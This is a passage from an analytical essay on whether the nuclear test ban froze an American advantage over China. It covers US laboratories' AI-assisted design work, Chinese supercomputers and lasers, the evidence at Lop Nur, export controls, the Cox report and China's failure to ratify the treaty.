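Officials now speak more boldly about new weapons. Williams told the subcommittee that simulation is essential for "designing and certifying the nuclear stockpile". He said NNSA was designing "novel and advanced capabilities" and studying several new weapons with the Pentagon, including better ways to destroy deeply buried targets. A team set up in 2025 aims to demonstrate a new system within two years and deliver it within two more. In September 2026 Williams wrote that he wanted weapons beyond those already planned (*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks). He argued that being able to field "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with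 new weapons of their own.

It is unclear from these statements what would be new. A weapon can count as new because of its case, its fuze or the missile that carries it, even if the laboratories tested the nuclear device inside it in the 1980s. Four years would be very fast for a new nuclear device, given that the W87-1 will take until the 2030s, but is more believable for a new weapon built around an old device. No American laboratory has put an entirely new nuclear device into service since testing ended in 1992, and Williams does not claim in his testimony that one could do so without a test explosion.

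If an American laboratory designed a new warhead without testing it, the argument that the ban freezes an American lead would become much stronger, because the ban would then hold back only states that lacked the codes and test records to do the same. Congress would also have to decide how much to trust the new design. The laboratory directors have usually told its members that existing warheads are sound, which is easier to promise.

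### How far the laboratories use AI

Williams wrote that the Genesis Mission, a White House programme President Trump launched in November 2025, would use AI and the government's classified data to "improve warhead designs", among other things. The work the laboratories have described so far is more modest and does not include a warhead.

At Livermore a language model helps design targets for the fusion laser, NIF. In a demonstration, a designer gave it a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a request in ordinary English. It wrote the input files for a physics code, ran thousands of simulations with different capsule shapes, and produced a new target design. NIF staff also use AI to search more than 98,000 records of past faults in the facility.

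The best-known case is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle about 11 feet long that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. Engineers gave a commercial AI model their requirements, and it produced thousands of possible designs. Simulations on El Capitan narrowed these down, engineers refined the rest with the model, and people made the final choice. A factory then 3D-printed the parts. In May 2026 NNSA dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. Williams called a machine its "principal designer", which seems overstated given how much the engineers did.

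NNSA (2026) says Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Much of that saving probably came from the 3D printing, but the agency gives no separate figure for it. The model ran on Venado, a computer at Los Alamos that is not connected to outside networks. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to run one of its models on the same machine, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The company described the nuclear part of that work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials.

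AI is much easier to use for designing a flight vehicle than a warhead, because engineers can drop the vehicle from an aircraft and see whether it works. For a warhead, an AI model could suggest more designs than people would think of and set up the simulations faster. But scientists would still have to evaluate the designs with a weapon code, and a model trained on a code's results will reproduce the code's errors. AI is therefore likely to help most with designs close to ones the United States has already tested, because scientists can check the results against records of its 1,054 test explosions.

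## From 1996: China's own simulation work and American controls on computers

When China stopped testing in July 1996, it had records of 45 explosions. It had tested smaller warheads but had not yet deployed most of the missiles meant to carry them, and its lasers and computers were far behind the American ones. If the ban froze China's position, Chinese weapons should have stayed the same since then while American ones improved. Whether this happened depends partly on what Chinese scientists were able to use in place of test explosions, and partly on how far the United States prevented them from replacing the tests.

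Yu Daguang, the engineer who had worked on China's first bombs, wrote in 2009 that the main nuclear powers had stopped testing but were still doing weapons research through numerical simulation and non-nuclear experiments. He argued that China should also learn to develop weapons without tests, and build the facilities for it. He wanted warheads that lasted longer in storage, were safer to handle and could get past an enemy's defences. Yu had been too old to work on the second generation of warheads and named no code or machine, so his article is evidence of what the laboratories wanted but not of what they had.

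### Codes and supercomputers

China keeps its weapon codes secret, but the IAPCM publishes a good deal about the software it uses for other work. Its JASMIN framework spreads a simulation over thousands of processors, so that physicists can write the physics without programming the communication between them. Other published IAPCM programs simulate the movement of radiation through a laser-fusion target or neutrons through a reactor. Weapon designers solve many of the same equations, so the secret codes probably share methods with the published ones, and some of the same people probably write both.

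Outsiders can't see how well China's secret simulation codes reproduce its old tests, which matters more than how advanced their computing methods are. Chinese designers have at most 45 of their own explosions against which to adjust and check a code, and the early tests had much poorer instruments.

China's progress in computers is much easier to document. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, built Tianhe-1A, which in November 2010 became the fastest computer on the TOP500 list of the world's supercomputers. Its successor, Tianhe-2, took first place in June 2013 with about 33,900 trillion operations a second. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, replaced it in June 2016 with about 93,000 trillion. Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight together led the list for five years without a break.

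Chinese centres then mostly stopped submitting their newest machines for ranking. Scientists described a successor to TaihuLight in a paper that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, but its full speed was known only from estimates. China returned to first place in June 2026 with LineShine.

The Tianhe and Sunway computers are good evidence of what Chinese engineers can build, but it is less certain that the Ninth Academy uses them for nuclear weapons work. IAPCM scientists have published results from codes they ran on Tianhe computers. The US government says that the same computers also served weapons work, but it has not published its evidence. National supercomputing centres also serve universities, weather forecasters and oil companies, and a weapons laboratory would more naturally run secret calculations on its own isolated machine.

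### The Shenguang lasers and the building at Mianyang

China's leaders had backed laser fusion since 1988, and the lasers that followed are named Shenguang, "divine light". According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *SG-II-U High Power Laser Facility* (2025), an upgraded version of the second laser began operating in 2016. After another upgrade in 2023, it fired 16 beams with a total energy of about ten kilojoules. The academy compares the laser's design and main components with those of the American National Ignition Facility (NIF), though NIF delivers about 200 times as much energy.

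The Ninth Academy has a larger laser, Shenguang-III, at its base in Mianyang, Sichuan. Its 48 beams can deliver about 180 kilojoules, less than a tenth of NIF's energy. Scientists can use it to study how radiation heats and squeezes a fuel capsule, but it is too small for ignition. In 2007 He Xiantu, the IAPCM physicist who had worked on the neutron bomb, and a colleague published a schedule under which China would reach ignition in about 2020. China has not announced reaching it.

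The next laser seems to be under construction in the same city. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at CNA, an American research organisation, identified the site from satellite photographs, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. He pointed to four outlying arms that would house laser bays and a central hall for the target chamber, a layout like NIF's. The story, which Doyle wrote for Reuters, also gives a researcher's estimate that the hall is 50 per cent larger than NIF's. Contract documents for the project refer to laser fusion, according to Paddison's CNN report, *China is building a giant laser*.

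The building is therefore almost certainly a laser fusion laboratory, but the laser's power is uncertain. A larger hall can hold a larger chamber or just more instruments, and nobody can work out a laser's energy from the roof of its building. Goodrich (2026) is more confident in *China's Hidden Quest to Win in Pulsed Power Fusion*. He captions a photograph from November 2025 as construction of a "better-than-NIF" laser, and places it on the Ninth Academy's own campus. He also lists a planned Shenguang-IV, which may be the machine the building is for. The same study covers pulsed power, in which a huge burst of electric current crushes the fuel, and says that one planned Chinese machine would, if completed, surpass anything the United States now operates.

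A laser of this kind can serve energy research, and China has a large civilian fusion programme. But this one is on a weapons academy's campus, so it will almost certainly serve weapons research too, as NIF does. The new data would be worth more to China than similar data are to the United States, because China has so few test records. But NIF took 13 years to reach ignition, even with better codes than China's, so China may wait a long time for the most useful data.

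### Reported experiments at Lop Nur

NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that in 2024 its journalists visited the tunnels where American scientists carry out subcritical experiments and saw the chamber. Outsiders studying Lop Nur, China's former test site, have to rely mainly on satellite images and what American officials choose to release.

The images leave no doubt that China has been building there. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, list about a dozen new concrete buildings near the airfield, at least one new tunnel in the northern test area, drill rigs, roads and a possible new test area in the east. The purpose of the construction has to be inferred, and they add that the work does not prove that China plans explosive tests.

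The case for subcritical work in particular comes from a study group at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body. In an image from August 2022, the group found what looks like a covered tunnel entrance, a line running from it along the ridges, and a tall chimney. China had already dug five tunnels at the site, so this would be the sixth. A chimney can ventilate a tunnel during digging, but the group doubted that ventilation alone would require such a tall one. It might instead release radioactive gases from a regular series of subcritical experiments. This interpretation rests on three guesses from one photograph, and the group also considers that the tunnel may be for explosions.

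The State Department, which has its own information, said in an August 2019 report that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The words "tests or experiments" cover both permitted and forbidden work. In 2026 Washington went further and accused China of a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denies. China is likely to be doing subcritical work at Lop Nur, because the treaty permits it and a state with ageing warheads, few test records and a tunnel complex has good reason to do it. The public evidence adds little to this inference.

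### American limits on computer sales

The United States had restricted computer exports to communist countries throughout the Cold War. After 1990 ordinary office computers kept reaching the speeds that officials had meant to control, so the Clinton administration raised the limits several times. Under the rules that took effect in 1996, an American company needed a licence to sell China a computer capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations a second if the buyer was military, or more than 7,000 million if the buyer was civilian. By a rough comparison, the civilian limit was well under one per cent of the speed of ASCI Red, the weapons computer that Sandia was then assembling.

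| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | New, higher speed limits for sales to China, stricter for military buyers |
| June 1997 | Ninth Academy, including the IAPCM, placed on the Entity List |
| February 2015 | Defence university behind Tianhe and three supercomputing centres listed |
| June 2019 | Sugon, a supercomputer maker, and an institute in Wuxi listed, with several chip companies |
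| April 2021 | Four more national supercomputing centres and three chip designers listed |
| October 2022 | Licence needed for goods going into any very fast Chinese supercomputer |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell controlled goods without a licence. The department added the Ninth Academy less than a year after China signed the treaty, and the academy is still listed.

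From the start, the rules did not always keep American computers out of Chinese military hands. In 1997 American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian use had ended up at a military research institute in Changsha. The company got it back. That autumn Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling China even mid-range machines, and officials to check on the machines afterwards. Two years later the administration raised the performance limits again because faster computers had again become common on the market.

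### The Cox report

In May 1999 a select committee of the House of Representatives published the unclassified version of its report on China's acquisition of American military technology. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired the committee, and all nine members, four of them Democrats, approved the text. The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information about seven American warheads, including the W88, the most advanced warhead on American submarines.

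Schneider quotes the committee as writing that China "may have also acquired classified U.S. nuclear weapons computer codes". The committee also counted about 600 American high-performance computers that China had bought, mostly legally, and warned that weapon designers could use such machines in place of tests.

A stolen American simulation code would have been more useful to China than a fast computer. American physicists adjust the uncertain numbers in their codes to match the results of their nuclear tests, so a code contains some of what they learned from testing. With the code, China would have had a small part of a test record it could never have built itself. But the Americans had tuned the numbers to their own designs, and without the test records, Chinese physicists could not easily have told where the numbers were reliable.

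The evidence for the theft of codes was thin, and the committee had accordingly said only that it "may" have happened. Los Alamos had dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, in March 1999, and investigators then found that he had copied weapon codes from a secure network onto an unsecured one and onto portable tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences but never with giving anything to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets in September 2000, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had held him in jail.

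Critics also attacked the broader charge. American intelligence agencies had reported that April that espionage had probably speeded up China's programme, but that they did not know whether China had obtained any design documents and saw no sign that its deployed force had changed as a result. In December a group at Stanford University, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, published an assessment that found errors of fact and overheated language in the report. A designer who knows the size and strength of a foreign warhead knows that such a weapon is possible, which can save years, but he must then work out how to make it. The public evidence still best fits the view that spying helped China but did not supply the warheads.

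The committee also suspected that China had not stopped testing. It wrote that nuclear tests for China's next warheads "may be continuing" at Lop Nur, a passage that Schneider (2026) cites as an early warning in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*. Schneider argues that a designer with American codes and a few small, hidden explosions could have kept improving warheads after 1996. His argument requires China to have had both the codes and the tests, and neither has been proven.

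### Chips for Tianhe-2

Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 both ran on American processors. In 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship more of them for Chinese supercomputers, and then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the department put the university that had built the two machines on the Entity List, along with the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, saying it believed the Tianhe computers were being used for work on nuclear explosives.

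The refusal delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by a couple of years. The university then replaced the Intel accelerators with its own, and the machine's speed rose from about 33,900 to 61,400 trillion operations a second. TaihuLight, which came out 14 months after the refusal became public, used only Chinese processors. The refusal must have strengthened the case in China for such a switch, but it did not cause this one, because TaihuLight's designers had begun work on the processors long before.

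Later listings targeted the Chinese suppliers themselves, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics, which design processors but relied on foreign factories or tools to make them. The rules of October 2022 removed the need to list particular organisations. A company now needs a licence to supply controlled goods for any supercomputer in China that can perform 100,000 trillion double-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

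Enforcement was patchy even against the most obvious target, the Ninth Academy. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that the academy had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020, although the Commerce Department had listed it more than twenty years earlier. Many of the chips were ordinary products that anyone in China could buy from a reseller.

### What the controls added to the Chinese case

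The treaty allows every country to run simulations, and by itself it gives neither side an advantage in computing. The American lead in computing in 1996 came from money and a head start. A Chinese planner could reasonably expect that lead to shrink as fast computers became cheap, and Beijing's negotiators seem to have expected this when they let laboratory work stay legal.

Export controls changed the argument because they were a deliberate attempt to keep the American lead, and after 2015 the US government openly connected them with nuclear weapons. Washington wanted China to do without nuclear tests while denying it the computers that American laboratories used in place of them. In 1993 Tan Han could only ask a question about American simulation, but anyone in Beijing who said that the ban favoured the side with better computers could now point to an American policy meant to ensure that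 it did.

There are good answers to this argument. The controls are American law and would exist without the test ban treaty. Some were older than the treaty, and China signed anyway. A government that thinks a rival is building up its nuclear forces has no obvious duty to sell it equipment, and China did not offer inspections of its supercomputing centres to show what they were used for.

More importantly, the controls probably denied China little that its weapon designers needed. A single Nvidia A100 chip, released in 2020, is about nine times as fast as ASCI Red on the same kind of arithmetic. The limit in the 2022 rules is nearly 100,000 times ASCI Red's speed, so a Chinese laboratory could stay far below it and still have more computing power than Livermore used for most of the first two decades of stewardship.

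Faster computers would still help China, but they cannot supply the test measurements it mostly lacks. The American controls on computers gave China much better grounds to complain about American intentions, but its limited test data still explains more of its handicap than its computers do.

### Was China's position frozen?

The simplest measure of the American lead is the number of warheads. For 1996, the table uses the Federation of American Scientists' later estimate for China and the US government's declassified total for its own stockpile. In 1993 Robert Norris estimated that China had 450 warheads, but later estimates, including his own, were roughly half that.

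| | 1996 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese warheads | about 230 | about 620 |
| American warheads | about 11,000 | about 3,700 |
| Chinese launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States | about 20 | about 475 |
| Most recent Chinese test that both sides acknowledge | 1996 | 1996 |

The 2026 Chinese figures come from Kristensen and colleagues, who caution that many of the launchers are new silos that may still be empty. Their total of 620 warheads depends on the assumption that China has made many for missiles it has not finished deploying. The ratio between the two arsenals has fallen from nearly 50 to one to about six to one.

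A test ban does not limit any of this, as Sha Zukang pointed out. The timing of China's buildup confirms it. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the "low 200s" as late as 2020, so it barely changed in the first 24 years after China signed, then nearly tripled in the next six, though the same ban applied throughout. Zhao attributes the early restraint to China's limited means and its leaders' choices, and the later growth to Xi Jinping's belief that a stronger arsenal would steady relations with the United States. American forecasters, who tended to assume steady growth, had overestimated the stockpile. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

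China's supply of warhead material limits its arsenal more firmly than the test ban does. China stopped making plutonium for weapons by about 1990, and Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that it holds about 2.9 tonnes, enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. To build many more, it would have to produce more plutonium. It is building reactors that could do so, though it says they are civilian. The Sasakawa group thinks China could have about 2,000 warheads by 2035 if it used these reactors for weapons. Schneider quotes a forecast of more than 6,000, which is inconsistent with the known plutonium.

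#### Designs

If the ban froze anything, it froze warhead design. The best source on this is Zhang's book, which draws on memoirs that weapon scientists began to publish in the 1990s. He counts 46 tests, one more than the usual figure. In his account, the designers finished two compact warheads before testing ended. They tested the first, for the DF-31 missile, in 1992, and used the last tests, up to 1996, for a still smaller one with a new kind of primary. Xiaodon Liang, reviewing the book in the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026), reports its conclusion that Chinese warheads were by then roughly comparable with American designs in explosive power for their size. Zhang also thinks that China's modern missiles could carry at least twice as many warheads as outsiders usually assume, and that China has little left to gain from testing.

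If Zhang is right, the 1986 warning succeeded, because the gap in weapon design was very wide when Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min wrote their proposal but had become narrow by the time the test ban froze it.

Readers disagree about how much of Zhang's account to accept. Schneider accepts what Zhang says about the warheads themselves, and even thinks that Zhang understates what China has now, since the book ends in 1996. But he thinks the two designs are likely Chinese versions of the American W88 and W76, adapted with the help of stolen information, while Zhang largely denies that espionage gave China much. Schneider explains China's progress since 1996 by hidden tests. Some of his evidence is weak. For example, he attributes figures for the DF-41 missile to the Chinese Rocket Force but cites a thread on an internet forum.

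The Sasakawa group doubts the other half of Zhang's argument. It thinks the most likely purpose of new tests at Lop Nur would be to make warheads smaller, so that several would fit on one missile. If that is the reason for the digging there, the designers had not finished this work by 1996. Kristensen and colleagues take a position in between. They think the DF-41 and the newest submarine missile could carry either of Zhang's two compact warheads, but they don't claim to know which.

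Zhang relies on people describing their own successes, in a country that honours them as heroes, and no foreign scientist has examined the warheads. None of the reviewers can correct for this. They disagree about whether Chinese designers advanced after 1992 by themselves, by spying or by cheating, but Zhang's conclusion that they did advance does not depend on which reviewer is right.

#### Variety and confidence

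China still has few warhead designs to draw on. The United States tested about 90 types of warhead and can reuse parts or ideas from any of them. China probably has a handful of modern types, the newest 30 years old. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a significantly different design would probably need new test explosions. China could avoid test explosions by staying close to a nuclear device it has already tested and supporting the changes with simulation and subcritical experiments.

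For example, the Pentagon's 2025 report says that China is probably pursuing weapons with yields below ten kilotons for regional use. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China could get one by modifying a warhead it already has, as the United States did with its W76-2. American laboratories work under the same restriction. In that sense the ban has frozen both countries, but the Americans have far more to choose from.

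Confidence in the existing warheads is the hardest thing to judge from outside. Chen Xueyin doubted in 1993 that anyone could trust such complicated weapons for 30 to 50 years, and the oldest of China's compact designs is now more than 30 years old. Most of the warheads are much younger than the designs. China had a little over 200 in 2020 and has about 620 now, so roughly two thirds must be less than seven years old. China has in effect taken Richard Garwin's advice to keep making fresh copies of a proven design, while most American warheads date from before 1990 and depend on refits and inspection. Making new warheads soon shows whether a factory can still build them properly, but not whether a small departure from the tested design matters.

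Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, believe the old inequality remains. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, they advise the United States against a return to full-scale testing because it already has the best data and computer models, and its rivals have far more to learn from new explosions. Li Bin and Chen Xueyin had used much the same reasoning in Beijing in 1993 to explain why China should not stop testing.

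## 1996 to 2026: why China has not ratified

China has publicly supported the test ban treaty since signing it, and for years it promised to ratify. It still has not, and its official statements give no clear reason. Outsiders have offered several explanations, including that China had conducted fewer nuclear tests than the United States.

### Promises and a text before the legislature

China attached a declaration to its signature in September 1996. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the declaration restated the government's aim of destroying all nuclear weapons, urged states with huge arsenals to keep cutting them, and opposed any state's use of espionage to abuse the treaty's verification rules. It did not mention that states had carried out unequal numbers of tests.

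The government came closer to making the freeze argument in its defence white paper of July 1998, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chinese Defence White Paper* (1998). The government complained that a few countries aimed disarmament at developing states while using their own advanced technology to seek "absolute security and military superiority". But the complaint concerned disarmament in general, and the same chapter listed the test ban treaty among the great advances of recent years.

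On 26 March 1999 President Jiang Zemin promised to submit the treaty for ratification, the Acronym Institute noted at the time. Sha Zukang, who had negotiated it, repeated the promise in Vienna on 6 October, a week before the US Senate voted on the treaty. According to the news report *China to Speed up Ratification Process of CTBT, Official Says* (1999), he said China would try to speed up the process after reviewing both the treaty and "the international security environment". That condition allowed China to delay ratification even before the Senate vote.

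President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told him the treaty was very low among the committee's priorities (Congressional Research Service, 2001). India and Pakistan then tested in May 1998, which made approval less likely. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when approval needed two thirds. Opponents argued mainly that the United States could not detect very small foreign explosions, and that nobody yet knew whether stockpile stewardship would keep American warheads reliable.

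The Senate's vote against the test ban is hard to reconcile with the argument that the ban would freeze an American lead. Chinese weapon scientists had feared the stockpile stewardship program, but most senators were unwilling to rely on it. If the ban did preserve an American lead, the Senate did not value that lead enough to accept the ban.

China's Foreign Ministry regretted the vote and said China would accelerate its own ratification. Later that month Jiang told the French president, Jacques Chirac, that China still meant to ratify. Chirac's spokeswoman added that the Chinese parliament had made an initial examination, the Taipei Times (1999) reported. By the spring of 2000 the government had submitted the treaty to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, but had not indicated when it might approve the treaty, according to *Russian Duma Approves Test Ban Treaty* (Bleek,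 2000). No vote has been announced in the 26 years since.

The legislature is unlikely to be the obstacle, because it approves treaties when the Communist Party's leaders want it to. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the legislature approved it less than four years later, in December 1996. China submitted the formal ratification documents on 25 April 1997.

Chinese officials gradually talked less about ratifying the treaty and more about its value. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' position paper of May 2010, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the government still promised to "continue to promote the ratification". At a conference in 2017, the Chinese delegation called the treaty a pillar of the international order (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Uphold International Consensus on Nuclear-Test-Ban, Safeguard International Peace and Security*, 2017).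 In a white paper on arms control published on 27 November 2025, the government endorsed the treaty again and stressed China's moratorium, according to *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (2026) by Alam and Singh of the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, an Indian research institute.

Russia's parliament approved the treaty in April 2000, six months after the US Senate refused, but Moscow withdrew its ratification in 2023. It did so to match the position of the United States, whose government had said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the CTBT Is").

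By November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can enter into force. Tonga was the latest to join, in July. The other nine are China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed; and Russia. In September 2025 the states that support the treaty called its prospect of entering into force "unclear" in the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025).

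### Trump's order and the charge of a secret test

At the end of October 2025, just before meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Two days earlier, Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) had reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, praised China's support for the test ban treaty.

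Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and later remarks by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, point out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons all the time without nuclear explosions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

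On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its work by "decoupling". Hansler and Atwood reported the speech for CNN in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*. DiNanno also suggested that Chinese testing had prompted Trump's order.

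Decoupling means setting off a device in a large underground cavity, so that less of the shock passes into the rock and reaches distant instruments. American scientists proposed it in 1959, and some claimed that a good enough cavity could make a 300-kiloton test look like one kiloton. Alam and Singh call that impractical and say the method is generally thought to fail above about ten kilotons. Even for a small explosion, a country has to dig the cavity unnoticed, keep it from collapsing and contain radioactive gases. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had tried it with nuclear devices, so China would have had to work out much of this by itself.

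Floyd replied the same day that the organisation's network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test explosion on that date, and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly three per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The explosion DiNanno described could have been below that limit, so the lack of a detection does not refute him.

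Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, some 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. He thought it was almost certainly a single explosion. The treaty organisation said that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from those data.

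By a common formula for explosions in hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of chemical explosive. An explosion inside a large enough cavity can look up to about 70 times smaller than it is, so the true yield could have been a few hundred tons. The formula is rough for such small events, but if China set off hundreds of tons that day, the cavity must have muffled the explosion almost as much as a cavity can. A much smaller nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or a natural tremor would also fit the recording.

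Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, calls the data from the treaty organisation and other civilian networks "inconclusive" in his October 2026 remarks, published by the association as *The CTBT at 30: Reinforcing the Norm Against Testing* (2026). That seems right, though the American government may have better evidence that it keeps secret. It also had reasons to make the charge when it did, since its last arms treaty with Russia had lapsed the day before and it wanted China to join talks on a new one. Alam and Singh suspect that Washington wanted to push China to be more open or to prepare the ground for its own tests, though neither motive would make the charge false.

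China denied it. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China keeps to its testing moratorium and its no-first-use policy, and he asked the United States to honour its own commitments.

American officials have since tried to improve their instruments. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to learn how to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the kind of test China allegedly carried out. The experiment suggests that Washington does not think existing monitoring is good enough, as Floyd had in effect conceded.

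### Waiting for the United States

The most common explanation is that China will ratify only after the United States does. Alam and Singh give this as China's position. In October 1999 the Foreign Ministry stressed how much American ratification would influence the treaty's entry into force, and in a 2014 article Sha argued that the Americans could "untie the nuclear knot". The timing also fits, as China's ratification process slowed soon after the Senate's vote and never recovered.

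China's legislature approved the Chemical Weapons Convention while the US Senate was still undecided, but China held back the formal documents until the day the United States delivered its own. This shows that China could have let its legislature approve the test ban and then waited for the United States before completing ratification. It is not clear proof that China habitually waits for the United States, since the convention was due to enter into force four days later and both governments wanted to be members from the start.

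The explanation that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first has never been tested, because the United States has not ratified. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote, and no president since has tried. Britain, France and Russia all ratified without waiting. China must therefore see some disadvantage in going first, and the explanation is incomplete without an account of what that disadvantage is.

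China's failure to ratify could simply be a matter of status. Russia withdrew its ratification to match the United States, though this did not change its own testing, and Chinese leaders may dislike accepting a stricter commitment than the strongest nuclear power has accepted. China can also offer ratification later in exchange for an American concession. These motives would have been enough to stall ratification, since no leader in Beijing urgently needed the treaty.

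### Keeping the option to test

A second possibility is that China wants to be able to test again, though its legal position gives this only limited support. By signing the treaty, China became obliged not to defeat its purpose, and in September 2016 China and the other four main nuclear powers stated jointly that a nuclear test would do so. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) treats their statement as confirming an existing duty. China is therefore already bound to much the same restraint as it would be after ratifying, at least until the treaty enters into force.

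Ratifying would make it harder for China to stop observing the test ban. A state that has only signed the treaty can end its obligation by declaring that it does not intend to join, while a state that has ratified would first have to withdraw its ratification publicly and explain why. Russia withdrew its ratification within a few weeks in 2023, so the obstacle is not large, but China cares more than Russia about its reputation among non-nuclear countries.

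The construction at Lop Nur fits the explanation that China wants to keep testing possible, and so would a hidden test in 2020. But most of the construction that worries US officials is recent, and China had already left the treaty unratified for most of two decades. The wish to keep testing possible may help to explain why China's leaders have not returned to the treaty since their nuclear build-up began. It is a weaker explanation for why China had not ratified by 2000, when it had a small arsenal and no obvious plan to enlarge it.

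### Dislike of inspections

Two of the disappointments Sha listed in 1996 concerned inspections. States could use their own intelligence to request one, and approval took only 30 votes on the Executive Council instead of the two-thirds majority of 34 that China had wanted.

The four-vote difference is too small to explain 30 years of delay. The fear of espionage behind it may matter more, since China's warning about espionage is one of the few specific reservations it put in writing when it signed. The American charge of 2026 can only have strengthened that fear. If the treaty were in force, Washington could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around Lop Nur, where China also does permitted work that it wants to keep secret.

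China has been slow to build its share of the monitoring network. It is to host 12 of the 337 facilities. The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* list six of these as certified, four as installed but not certified, one as under construction and one as planned. China received its first certification in 2016, 20 years after signing the treaty. It received its most recent in August 2025, for a station at Kunming that detects very low-frequency sound.

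But Chinese ratification alone would not let inspectors in. On-site inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, and eight other states would still have to ratify it first. The monitoring stations already operate without Chinese ratification. Fear of inspections would be a good reason to hold back only if Chinese leaders expected the other eight to follow, and India has shown no sign of doing so. China could get credit for ratifying while giving up almost no secrecy, which suggests that inspections are not the main reason it has held back.

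### The freeze argument as a reason not to ratify

None of the official statements from 1996 to 2026 described above gives the unequal number of tests, or American computers, as a reason for not ratifying. Sha, the official best known for repeating the freeze argument, did complain about the test counts in his 2014 article. But he wrote it to urge politicians to bring the treaty into force, which he said he had worked for since 1996.

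Chen Feng, a columnist for the Chinese news site Guancha, came closer to connecting China's gaps in weapons knowledge with its failure to ratify in June 2020, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a test. In Alam and Singh's summary, Chen argued that China's few tests had left gaps that subcritical experiments could not fully fill, and that China could fill them with less political damage if the Americans tested first. But he was discussing how China should respond to an American test, not ratification. Chinese writing on nuclear policy is extensive and much of it is not public, so someone may well have made the connection.

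The freeze argument also fits poorly with China's conduct. China's moratorium on testing keeps its warhead designs where they are, whether or not it ratifies the treaty. A government that found the freeze intolerable would have to test. American ratification would not make the two countries' test records more equal, so if China objected to that inequality, it would gain nothing by waiting for the United States. The argument may still matter indirectly, because the weapon scientists who wanted more tests in 1996 had an obvious interest in keeping the question open, and a leadership with no pressing reason to ratify could easily go along with them.

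The same reasoning is much more visible in China's refusal to negotiate over warhead numbers. Beijing has consistently turned down three-way talks with the United States and Russia because its stockpile is so much smaller. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed only on a vague promise of dialogue about nuclear risks. *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*, a commentary in the Hindustan Times, concludes that China will not join real talks until it reaches parity. On the Pentagon's forecast, that would happen in about 2035, when China would match the roughly 1,780 warheads that the United States and Russia each keep ready.

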